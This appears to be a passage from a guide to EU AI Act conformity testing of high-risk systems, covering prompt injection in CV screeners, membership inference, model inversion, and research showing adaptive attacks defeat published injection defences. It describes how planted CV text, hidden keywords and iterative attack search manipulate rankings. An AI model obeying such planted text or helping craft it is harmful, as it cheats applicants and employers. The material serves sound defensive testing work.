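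The main lesson for conformity assessment is that testers have to try an *adaptive attack* on a defence, which they design after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the provider then changes the defence, the testers have to design a new attack. Suppose a provider adds a filter that looks for planted instructions in CVs. A tester who tries only published injections learns whether the filter stops those, but very little about whether it would stop an applicant who keeps rewriting the text to get past it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that language-model research risks repeating the cycle of flawed defences and corrected evaluations.

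An attack described as adaptive may still be weak. The designers of the broken defences had also argued that their defences withstood adaptive attacks. A provider that tests its own product under internal control runs the same risk of relying on attacks that are too weak.

Some warning signs can reveal that a test used a weak attack. For example, an attack should succeed more often as the limit on changes to the input loosens, and always when there is no limit. An attacker who can see the model should also do at least as well as one who can only query it. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases. A provider can use the signs to reject a bad test, but a test without them may still be weak.

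Adaptive attacks are also hard to standardise. RobustBench describes them as too time-consuming and too specific to each defence for a common benchmark, so it runs a fixed set of attacks and accepts only certain kinds of model. A regulator that prescribed a fixed set of attacks could hardly bar from the market every product whose design was unsuited to them.

### What changes when the system reads text

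Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which is itself unsolved. Much of the difficulty comes from having no clear bound on what the attacker may change. Image tests need a limit because if the attacker replaces the cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Inserting "not" into a reference is a small edit that can reverse its meaning, while a whole page of white text changes nothing that a recruiter sees. A tester could cap the length of the planted text, but real applicants would ignore the cap unless the product cut off long CVs.

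Searching for attacks is also harder with text, because text consists of separate units with nothing in between, which makes gradients much less useful. With images, gradients make the search manageable even though a single CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values and up to 17 permitted settings for each, has as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible versions. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, so a system may score well only because its testers lacked skill.

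In the toy classifier, a pixel can only raise or lower the sum. Text in a CV can also act as an instruction, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker can therefore aim for an action, such as e-mailing a personnel file to a stranger, as well as a wrong answer. Actions are often easier to judge than answers, because a tester can check whether the system sent the e-mail. The harder part is building a realistic test environment with working tools.

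Some testers avoid that work by simulating the tools and using another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that works much like the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same attacks. When an attack is meant to trigger an action, a log of what the system did is better evidence than the judge's verdict.

The attack surface includes everything the system reads, such as user messages, uploaded files, retrieved web pages and tool results. An attack may also take several steps, and outside researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs, which makes it hard for them to improve the attack. The provider can usually record at least its own system's tool calls, so it has less excuse for a crude test.

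Outputs also vary between runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Athalye and colleagues faced a similar problem with randomised image defences, and in some tests they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. That strict rule suited researchers who wanted to prove a defence broken, but a provider that copied it would count an injection that works nine times in ten as a failed attack. If a provider uses another company's model over the internet, that company may also update the model without notice, and the provider's old test results may no longer hold.

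Some of Rando and colleagues' pessimism applies less to high-risk systems. They object that a general-purpose model has no single task against which to define failure, but a CV-ranking tool has an intended purpose, so its provider can list the unacceptable outcomes before testing. The intended purpose does not limit what an attacker can write, however. Rando and colleagues also acknowledge the view that unconstrained attackers are the real problem and that bounded tests were always a simplification. This view seems right for conformity assessment, because the law concerns real applicants. A bounded text test is still useful for comparing two versions of a product.

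### Leaks behind correct answers

Privacy attacks differ even more from the classical test. The addiction clinic's model could predict every relapse correctly and keep its answers under every permitted change to the input, which would give it perfect accuracy under attack. It could still reveal who had been a patient by being more confident about former patients. The insurer submits the record unchanged, so a limit on changes would not prevent this.

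For a small model, membership inference is fairly well defined. The tester knows the training records, can hold similar ones back, and can retrain the model without a given record to measure its effect. Rando and colleagues explain why this approach fails for large generative models. Developers rarely disclose the training data, retraining costs too much, and texts overlap. A model may be able to recount the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopaedia articles without having been trained on the book. If testers collect "non-member" texts afterwards, these may differ from the training data in date or other ways, and the attack may detect that difference rather than membership.

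If the clinic trained its own model, it can avoid most of these problems. The provider of the letter-writing assistant knows which letters it added to the purchased model, but not what data the supplier had trained it on. It can test for leaks of the letters, but has to ask the supplier about the rest.

A different kind of proof is possible here. *Differential privacy*, a training method that adds measured random noise, gives a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. The limit holds against any later attack, but if it is loose, the guarantee is weak.

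| | Classical image test | Prompt injection | Privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Colour values, each by at most 8 out of 255 | Any text that the attacker can get the system to read | Often only the choice of queries |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A changed result or an unauthorised action | The attacker learns about the training data, even from correct answers |
| What a proof can cover | For some images, that no permitted change alters the label | In practice not the model's response to every text, but possibly that the surrounding software blocks an action | With differential privacy, the influence of any one record |
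| What access the tester needs | The model's parameters, for gradient attacks | A way to plant text, plus details of the defences and logs of actions | Queries or parameters, plus known training records to check the results |

### What ISO/IEC 24029 covers

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main set of international documents on testing neural networks for robustness. Part 1, a technical report published in 2021, is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 covers the formal methods that can produce a proof. According to Part 2, the set of valid English sentences is infinite, whereas the set of images of a given size is finite. Part 3, on statistical methods, is not yet a finished standard, but ISO/IEC has registered a final draft for approval.

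ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) requires developers to set thresholds, justify them in the documentation, and test disturbances both singly and in meaningful combinations. It also calls for them to specify at the outset which disturbances the system should withstand. This fits Article 9(8) of the AI Act, which requires metrics and thresholds to be defined before testing. But the developer chooses the values, and many of the disturbances given as examples are accidental, such as background noise or Austrians using a system designed for the German spoken in Germany.

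The draft has a clause on adversarial robustness but no heading on prompt injection, membership inference or model inversion. It defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", a definition the leaking clinic model would meet. It also focuses on the neural network, so it largely leaves out the permissions and tools around a language model. A provider can use the draft's procedure in a test plan but will need other sources for the attacks.

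### The case for context-specific standards

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that general standards of this kind leave providers too much to interpret. It holds that a tester must first specify what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"), because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. The answers depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

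They compare two studies of medical image classifiers that use the same type of neural network. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer detector with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and checked whether it still worked on American ones. The comparison shows how much test methods vary, but it is weaker evidence that they should vary. Someone could also tamper with a chest X-ray, and the kidney-cancer detector will also have to work on images from unfamiliar hospitals.

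Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, with domain-specific standards beneath them that list the relevant disturbances. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, to which providers could contribute methods and experience between formal updates. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission's first standardisation request already asked for domain-specific specifications where relevant. The Commission's research centre, however, has favoured a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary.

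For attack testing, the repository is the most useful part of the proposal, because published injections go out of date quickly and a standard takes years to revise. It would need independent review, since providers have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass.

Tamponi and colleagues write about robustness, which the Act separates from cybersecurity, but they include deliberate attacks, and a provider can already use their two questions. For the CV tool, the ranking by the employer's criteria must stay stable even when an applicant plants instructions anywhere in an uploaded file. For the clinic's model, the first question needs rewording, because what must stay stable is how little an outsider can learn about who was a patient.

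## Deciding which attacks to test and who can test them

Few systems are equally exposed to prompt injection, membership inference and model inversion, so a provider has to choose which attacks to test and record why it left the others out. prEN 18282 also puts this work before testing, in its clauses on circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats. Three invented systems, all high-risk under Annex III, show how the choice works:

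- System A screens job applications. A software company built it on another company's language model, which it reaches over the internet. The system reads each CV, scores it against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist.
- System B is a credit-scoring model that a bank trained on its own customers' repayment records. Branch staff and outside loan brokers use it. The bank is both provider and deployer.
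- System C identifies people at a distance from camera images, so that a stadium can spot banned spectators. Its provider trained the face-recognition model on photographs of several thousand named people, and the software runs on a computer at each stadium.

### The scoping procedure

The provider first decides which components belong to the system under test. According to Mondaq, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and apply the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions. The guidelines concern classification rather than testing, but a provider that draws a narrower boundary for its attack tests should expect to be asked why. For System A, the boundary should include the program that converts CVs to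 plain text, since that program determines whether white text on a white page reaches the language model.

The next step is to identify the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to change, learn or misuse. System A's assets are the ranking, the other applicants' files and any permissions the system has, such as sending e-mail. The assets of Systems B and C are mainly the training data and the model itself.

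The provider then lists every channel by which outsiders' data enters, and notes which component reads it. Besides CV uploads, these channels can include some that are easier to forget, such as reference letters, file properties and web pages that the system opens from a link in the CV. A channel that calls for injection tests in one product may not need them in another, because a different component reads it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides CV screening into parsing, conversion to numbers, scoring, short-listing and a final human decision. In some products the scoring stage only measures how similar two lists of numbers are, one for the CV and one for the job description. This calculation can't follow a hidden instruction, although an applicant can still raise the score by copying words from the advertisement.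 In other products a language model extracts the facts and scores the applicant in a single step, so a hidden instruction reaches the component that sets the score.

The fourth step is to name the attackers and the access each of them has:

- With input-only access, the attacker can put data into the system but sees no output. A job applicant who gets no reply is in this position.
- With black-box access to results, the attacker can query the system and see its decision, such as "loan refused".
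- With black-box access to scores, the attacker also sees exact scores or confidence values, which carry much more information about the model.
- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and knows its defences.

Attackers can often get better access easily. An applicant who knows which product an employer uses might open a trial account as an employer, rewrite a CV until it ranks first, and then apply for the real job. The provider should plan for the best access an attacker could realistically obtain, even if the application form gives applicants much less.

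After that, the provider states the harm and who suffers it. The answer should be specific, such as a qualified applicant losing an interview to somebody who planted an instruction, rather than "reputational damage". The fact that a recruiter makes the final decision is a weak reason to skip a test, because a recruiter who reads the top ten of four hundred CVs cannot tell who should have been among them. Mondaq reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status either.

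Finally, the provider marks each attack as relevant or not and gives a reason that an assessor can check. For example, the bank could write that prompt injection is not relevant to System B because the system accepts only numbers and menu choices, and no component interprets text. The assessor can confirm this from the input specification, but could not check a bare statement that "prompt injection is unlikely". The provider should also name the change that would reverse the decision, such as adding a free-text field.

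### The procedure applied to the three systems

| | System A: job applications | System B: credit scoring | System C: face identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | File converter, prompts, language model, filters, connected tools | Scoring model, branch software, broker website | Cameras, face model, stored list, stadium computer |
| Main assets | The ranking, other applicants' files, the system's permissions | Customers' repayment records | Training photographs, the list of banned people |
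| Outsiders' data | CVs, letters, linked web pages | Numbers and menu choices | Camera images |
| Attacker to plan for | An applicant who has practised on a trial account | A broker who sees exact scores | Someone who has copied the software from a stadium computer |
| Main harm | A better applicant loses an interview | An outsider learns who borrowed from the bank | An outsider obtains a likeness of a real person |
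| Prompt injection | Test first | Not relevant: no component interprets text | Not relevant: no component interprets text |
| Membership inference | Mostly for the model's developer | Test first | Relevant |
| Model inversion | Mostly for the model's developer, as training-data extraction | Relevant, lower priority | Relevant, test first |

System A needs indirect prompt injection tests first because anyone who can apply for a job can attempt the attack. Direct injection comes second because only the employer's own recruiters type into the system. The provider has not trained any model on personal data, so it has no training records of its own to leak.

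If the provider fine-tunes System A, training the purchased model further on past applications, the model may memorise details about earlier applicants. Membership inference and training-data extraction then become relevant. System A could also leak old CVs without being trained on them. If it looks them up for comparison, a planted instruction might get it to copy one into its answer. This leak counts as prompt injection because the system retrieved the CV from a database rather than from memorised training data.

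For System B, membership inference fits both the data and the attacker. A broker who knows a client's income and debts and sees an exact score could use the insurer's method from the clinic example to infer that the client has borrowed from this bank before. That is less harmful than exposing the clinic's patients, but the harm would be greater if the bank trained the model mainly on customers who fell behind with repayments. Inversion ranks lower. An attacker might estimate a missing figure, such as income, from the score and the other fields, but the model's general patterns would allow much the same guess about people who were never in the training data.

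The bank could weaken the membership attack by showing brokers a band from A to E instead of an exact score, though it would still have to test how much the bands reveal. If the bank added a box for "reason for the loan" and let a language model read the answers, System B would also need prompt injection tests.

System C comes closest to the classic inversion case. Its model has learned the faces of particular people, and a thief with a copy of the software can run as many attempts as he likes unnoticed. Testing for inversion would be less urgent if the provider kept the model on its own server and returned only "match" or "no match", or if it had trained the model on artificial faces.

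Systems like the stadium's usually store each face on the list of banned people as a string of numbers called a template. People on the list need not have been in the training data, so reconstructing a face from a template is not model inversion in the strict sense. But the attacker can use much the same step-by-step search, and the person whose face is reconstructed suffers the same harm, so the provider should test both model inversion and template reconstruction.

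### Checking the list for gaps

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) provides a list of 40 risk sources that can be used to catch omissions. The paper splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted. Only 27 directly concerned risks specific to AI, while 40 prescribed processes and 20 prescribed documents. The list comes from the raters' notes, and its technical group includes data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial input, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of model flaws.

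A provider can go through the list and write beside each entry an attack to test or a reason for having none. Data poisoning applies to System B because the bank retrains the model on new repayment records that borrowers can partly influence. Adversarial input applies to System C because a banned spectator may wear something designed to confuse the face model, which would probably worry the stadium more than inversion. For System A, the entry on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, belongs in the statement of harm because a successful injection does more damage when the recruiter trusts the ranking.

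The list has limits as a check on the three attack families. Like Article 15(5), it does not name prompt injection, and it covers membership inference and model inversion only through the general entry on confidentiality attacks. Three entries on sensitive information rest on Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendments replaced with Article 4a. All four raters were AI specialists from the same institution, and they agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risks, the question that matters most here. Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum and advise against using it as a compliance checklist, since Article 9 requires providers to identify every known and reasonably foreseeable risk. Filling in every entry therefore does not prove that the scope is complete, although a blank entry can reveal a gap.

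### Who can run which test

The bank holds System B's parameters and training records, so it can run every relevant test itself or hire a tester. System C's provider is in a similar position, except that its test data are biometric. Article 4a allows providers to process special categories of personal data, such as biometric data, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. It does not mention security testing, and it forbids giving other parties access to the data. A provider therefore can't rely on it to run an inversion test, or to give an outside testing firm a set of faces collected for bias checks. The provider needs a separate basis in data protection law.

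System A is harder, because its provider answers for a model that it did not make and can't inspect. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the model's developer can deal with some risks more reliably than the companies that build on it. Their examples include the reproduction of sensitive training data, against which every one of those companies would otherwise have to build its own safeguard. They also point out that a developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has connected the model to particular tools. Applied to attack testing, this suggests the following division:

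| Test | System A's provider | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Injection through a CV in the finished product | Yes: it has the prompts, filters and tools | Only with access to the product |
| Injection using the model's gradients | Only with the parameters | Yes |
| Leakage of the original training data | Can try prompts, but can rarely confirm a hit | Yes: it has the data |
| Leakage of past applications used for fine-tuning | Yes: it has the records | Only if the provider shares the records |
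| Tampering with the original training data | Can look for odd behaviour at most | Yes |

If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters, the provider can take over only part of this work. It could run gradient attacks itself, but without the original training data it could do little more about leaks from that data.

### What the developer must pass on

Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on those models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes a general description of the model, technical instructions for integrating it, the acceptable use policy and broad information about the training data. It does not include the results of attack tests. Annex XI is more detailed and covers the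 developer's adversarial testing for the most capable models, but developers owe that documentation only to the authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model developers, follows the same division. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the Code, marks each item as intended for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Developers should give downstream providers their items without being asked. They release the rest only when the AI Office requests it, for its own purposes or on behalf of a national authority. An authority investigating System A could therefore learn more about the language model than the company that declared the system compliant.

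The Code also has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models, which requires developers to evaluate the models in use with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues list the four risks that every developer covered by the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. System A's provider could read an excellent report on these risks and still not know how often a planted sentence changes a ranking.

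According to an online encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta had declined to sign the Code by January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. The Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a presumption of conformity, but according to recital 41 of the 2026 amendments, codes of practice do not give one. In any case, the Code concerns the developer's duties, so a signature is not evidence that System A meets Article 15.

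### The information gaps in recruitment

Punzi and colleagues studied a system very similar to System A, a recruitment tool that uses another company's model without further training. They worked with developers and compliance staff at a partner bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The cybersecurity questions cover, among other things, which attackers the provider has identified, whether it has protected the system against hidden white text in CVs, and what it knows about the model's vulnerabilities.

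A provider that uses a closed model may be unable to answer some of these questions. Punzi and colleagues trace the problem to the difference between the two annexes, which the Code leaves largely in place. They argue that access to the fuller documentation would help downstream providers meet their duties. Developers can also withhold details as trade secrets, and they usually have more expertise and bargaining power than their customers. An employer that uses the system then also knows little about the model, so it can't supervise the system properly, and a rejected applicant may get a poor explanation.

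Punzi and colleagues base these findings on a reading of the law and the Code. They did not test what developers disclose when asked, and they have not yet evaluated their questions with users in real recruitment projects. Some developers may disclose more than the law requires. Still, the legal analysis is convincing, and it means a provider can't count on receiving attack test results unless it has negotiated for them.

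Article 25(4) is the main legal basis for such a negotiation. Under the final text of the amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. The duty also covers components that are not general-purpose models, so if System C's provider had bought its face model, it could rely on Article 25(4) even though it would have no claim under Article 53. For Annex III systems, the paragraph applies only from 2 December 2027, when the provider already needs its finished test results.

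Article 25(2) goes further but covers a different situation, in which a company turns somebody else's finished AI system, such as a general office assistant, into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share its documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that finds such a clause in the terms should look for another supplier, because the provider has prohibited that use and opted out of helping with it.

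### Usage terms and unannounced updates

A developer's usage terms may forbid customers to bypass the model's safeguards or send it hostile inputs, which is what an injection test does. Annex XII at least requires the developer to hand over its acceptable use policy, so the provider can check this before it commits to a model. Testing without permission is risky. The developer might detect the test and suspend the account halfway through, and if the live product runs on the same account, recruiters would lose their service too. The developer might also flag the account and start blocking its inputs. The measured attack success rate would then be lower than the rate an ordinary applicant would achieve, and the provider might wrongly credit its own defences for the difference.

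If a provider writes that its supplier's terms did not allow a test, the assessor should still record the test as missing. The terms explain why the test is missing, but they do not make the attack irrelevant, and Article 15 puts the duty on the provider whatever it has agreed with its supplier.

Even when the provider has permission to test, the model and the filters around it can change without notice. Punzi and colleagues include model updates outside the provider's control among the risks to analyse, and suggest version control and monitoring for unusual outputs. System A's provider should use a dated version of the model wherever the developer offers one, and record the version with every test. It can also rerun a small, fixed set of tests each week. If the results shift although nothing in System A has changed, the model has probably changed, and the provider has to decide how much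 to retest.

### Contracts, developers' reports or another model

In principle, a contract can solve most of these problems. For System A, it should permit attack testing from a separate account, fix the model version, require notice before any change, and allow the provider to show the results to authorities. But a small software company has little bargaining power and will usually be offered standard terms. Article 25(4) encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that the Office has not yet published any. They suggest starting from model clauses for public procurement and samples from the Society for Computers & Law. A provider that can't get every clause should insist on permission to test and a fixed version, because without them it can't produce reliable evidence of its own.

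Developers' test reports are most useful for what the provider can't test, such as leaks from the original training data. The provider should reuse a report only if it names the same model version, describes the attacks and states how many attempts the testers made. Even then, the report can't replace a test of the finished product. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the model and added oversight tools, the system did much better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is a single anecdote about a different kind of system, but System A would also meet people its developer never tested it against, including applicants with a strong reason to manipulate it.

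A provider that switches to an open-weight model no longer depends on the developer's permission and updates, at least if the licence allows the use. It keeps its own copy, which nobody else can alter, and can attack it as often as it wants. However, Punzi and colleagues note that companies often choose closed models because these perform better on benchmarks. Applicants can also download the same open model and practise attacks on it with white-box access. The provider may receive less paperwork too, since Article 53(2) frees developers of most free and open-source models from the documentation duties. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement for such models, which is awkward when the provider has downloaded the files and never dealt with the developer.

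For System A, the provider's first choice should be a closed model with a fixed version and written permission to test, along with the developer's report on training-data leaks. If the developer refuses permission, changing the model is better than placing an untested product on the market. The provider should settle this before building the product, while the model is still easy to change.

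## Testing for prompt injection

An injection test of System A, the job-application screener, should measure how often applicants can move up the ranking by planting text in their CVs, and find the worst thing that planted text can make the system do. Both are necessary because nobody has found a way to completely stop language models from following planted instructions.

### Why the attack works

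*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had dealt with users who type hostile text themselves. Greshake and colleagues showed that when an application mixes its operator's instructions with text from elsewhere, anyone who can write that text can attack the application remotely.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an attack on website databases. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's entry straight into a command, a visitor who types SQL into the name field may be able to read or change the whole database. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

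In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C warns developers that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give priority to its operator, or scan for attacks, but each of these is an attempt to add the missing distinction.

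He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises limiting what a deceived model can do, and reconsidering whether to use one at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

A tester can only estimate how often prompt injection attacks succeed, and then check separately what the surrounding software would let the model do after a successful attack. With SQL injection, the tester can rule out the vulnerability by reading the code and confirming that every query is parameterised.

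### Listing the forbidden outcomes

Before testing, the provider lists what no applicant's text may cause. For System A, the list could be:

- The applicant rises in the ranking because of planted text.
- Another applicant's score falls because of it.
- The system reveals another applicant's file or its own standing instructions.
- The system sends a message, opens a link or changes a record without the recruiter asking for it.

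Direct injection by the employer's staff needs its own entry, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and an attack from another. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gives the example of waiving a mandatory qualification, which an HR administrator may do and an ordinary recruiter may not. The study tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Without controls, unauthorised insiders succeeded about 65% of the time. Explicit permission rules, with the user's identity supplied by the application rather than by the user's text, cut this to 1%.

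The tester also has to check that a real administrator's exceptions still go through, because a system that refused everybody would score perfectly against attacks but be useless to the employer.

### Comparing matched CVs

To tell whether planted text changed a ranking, a tester needs to know what the ranking would have been without it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a job description for an IT support specialist and ten invented CVs, and asked it to rank the CVs. They then added one or two sentences to a single CV and compared its new rank with the old one. They did this over 100 rounds, shuffling the CVs each time because their order can affect the result.

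The added text was either a compliment, which described the applicant as exceptionally good, or an order to place the applicant above everyone else. Neither added a qualification. When all ten applicants were equally experienced, the results were:

| Model | Added text | Average rise in places | Rounds in which the CV rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Compliment | 4.2 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 | 85.4% |
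| GPT-4o-mini | Compliment | 0.6 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 | 59.7% |

On one of the models, a compliment worked as well as an order, so a test that plants only orders could miss an equally effective attack. Baxi and colleagues also ran pools in which five applicants had ten years' experience and five had five years'. On DeepSeek-V3.2, an order moved one of the less experienced applicants up by 6.5 places on average. Neither model is current and the experiment used a single job description, so the numbers don't predict how System A would behave, but the same method can be used to test it.

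The benefit shrank as more applicants in the pool planted text in their CVs, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it almost vanished once about 80% of them did. A tester who planted text in every CV at once to save time would therefore see little change and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

A CV can also rise in the ranking by chance. If a model ordered ten equal CVs at random, each would have a 45% chance of ranking higher in the second run than in the first. Testers therefore also need to compare clean runs with each other to learn how much the ranking changes without an attack.

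For System A, suppose sixty people apply for a job and the recruiter reads a shortlist of ten. The tester picks twenty CVs that normally rank between 11th and 40th, since a CV at the top can't rise. The tester makes three versions of each: a clean one, one with planted instructions, and one with harmless text of the same length in the same place. The tester then runs the whole pool with each version in turn, leaving the other 59 CVs unchanged.

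Suppose the clean versions reach the shortlist in 4% of runs, the versions with harmless added text in 5%, and the versions with planted instructions in 37%. The instructions then account for about 32 percentage points of the increase, and the presence of extra text for about 1. The report should give all three figures and the number of runs behind them, because the number of runs affects how strong the evidence is.

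### What to plant, and where

Job applicants who hide text in their CVs mostly hide lists of skills rather than instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ for text that a computer extracts but a person can't see. About 1% of the CVs contained such text. Over 90% of those contained no hidden instruction, and in some the applicant had hidden requirements copied from job advertisements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding skills may work better than hiding instructions, because many screening tools first sort a CV into fields and match keywords, which could discard an instruction but count a hidden skill.

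System A's provider should test for hidden keywords, because they change the ranking through text that the recruiter can't see. Some people would not call them prompt injection, since they contain no instructions. An invented job title in plain view is a different problem, because the system evaluates the claim as intended and the employer has to find the lie by checking references.

Applicants who hid instructions most often combined several well-known tricks, and Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised attacks. These findings are good evidence of the minimum a test must include, but weak evidence of what a determined applicant could do, so they don't justify testing only crude attacks. The detectors searched for hidden text and would have missed an injection in plain view, and the data don't show which attacks changed a ranking. Instructions also made up 9.5% of cases in the more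 recent of the two collections, against 4.3% in the one that goes back to 2019.

A simple grid helps the tester cover the combinations. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 16 attacks by combining four kinds of planted content, including instructions, hidden keywords and invented experience, with four positions in the CV, such as the end of the document and its metadata. They counted an attack as successful when the model moved an applicant to a higher category, for example from "no match" to "potential match". Some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. System A's provider can build the same grid for each channel in its scope, including reference letters and linked web pages.

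The ways of hiding text depend on the file format. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) covers eight methods for web-style documents, such as white text, a font size of zero and invisible characters, plus text left in plain view. PDF and word-processor files allow others, such as placing text behind an image or outside the edge of the page. The tester should upload every format that the product accepts, through the same form that applicants use. If the file converter drops the planted text, the tester should log that the attack failed at that point, because a later version of the converter might let the text through.

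### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Published attacks are the easiest place to start. The best-known public set is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 for testing AI assistants that use tools. The assistant gets ordinary tasks in simulated e-mail, chat, travel and banking software, and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instruction. Software then checks whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases.

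AgentDojo's tasks are still useful, but its attacks are mostly of historical interest because newer defences stop nearly all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping known attacks is little proof of security. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks tailored to each of 12 published defences, testing ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

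Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text to distinguish it from trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attacks 96%.

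The gap arises because developers know the published attacks when they build a defence. They may train the model on these attacks or adjust a filter until it catches them, so the defence does well on them and similar ones. The same gap can arise when a provider reruns its own fixed set of attacks after every change until the product passes.

A fixed set of attacks is still worth running. It can expose gross faults, which the provider can correct before paying for more expensive tests, and it lets the provider compare two versions of a product on identical attacks. But an assessor should give almost no weight to a low attack success rate on a fixed set alone.

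### Attacking the deployed defences

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, sees how well it works, and revises the best attempts. Nasr and colleagues automated this in several ways. In their search method, a language model wrote new versions of the planted text after reading about earlier attempts and the target's responses. They generally recommend rewriting text this way rather than using gradients.

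For System A, the attacking program would write a passage, place it in a CV, submit the CV and receive the score. If a filter flagged the passage, the program would also receive that result, with the filter's confidence if the product calculates one. The test should use the defences the provider will ship, with the same settings.

The tester should search for effective injection text on one set of applicants and measure its success on another. An applicant with a trial account can practise with the real job advertisement but doesn't know who else will apply. Counting text that works only against the practice pool would overstate the danger.

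Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, though perhaps less than developers hope. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a harmless request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information. Secrecy therefore offered only modest protection, and the provider should give its testers a full description of how the defence works.

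Weak attacks are the most common reason that a good test result is uninformative. Testers can check for this by running the same attack with the defences switched off. If it still fails, the test has provided no evidence about the defences. Testers can also look at how the attack's success rate changed over time. Nasr and colleagues' program did badly at first against Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether an input distracts a model from a simple secret task. The program then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who had stopped early would have reported a strong defence. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the tester should report that.

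### Adding human testers

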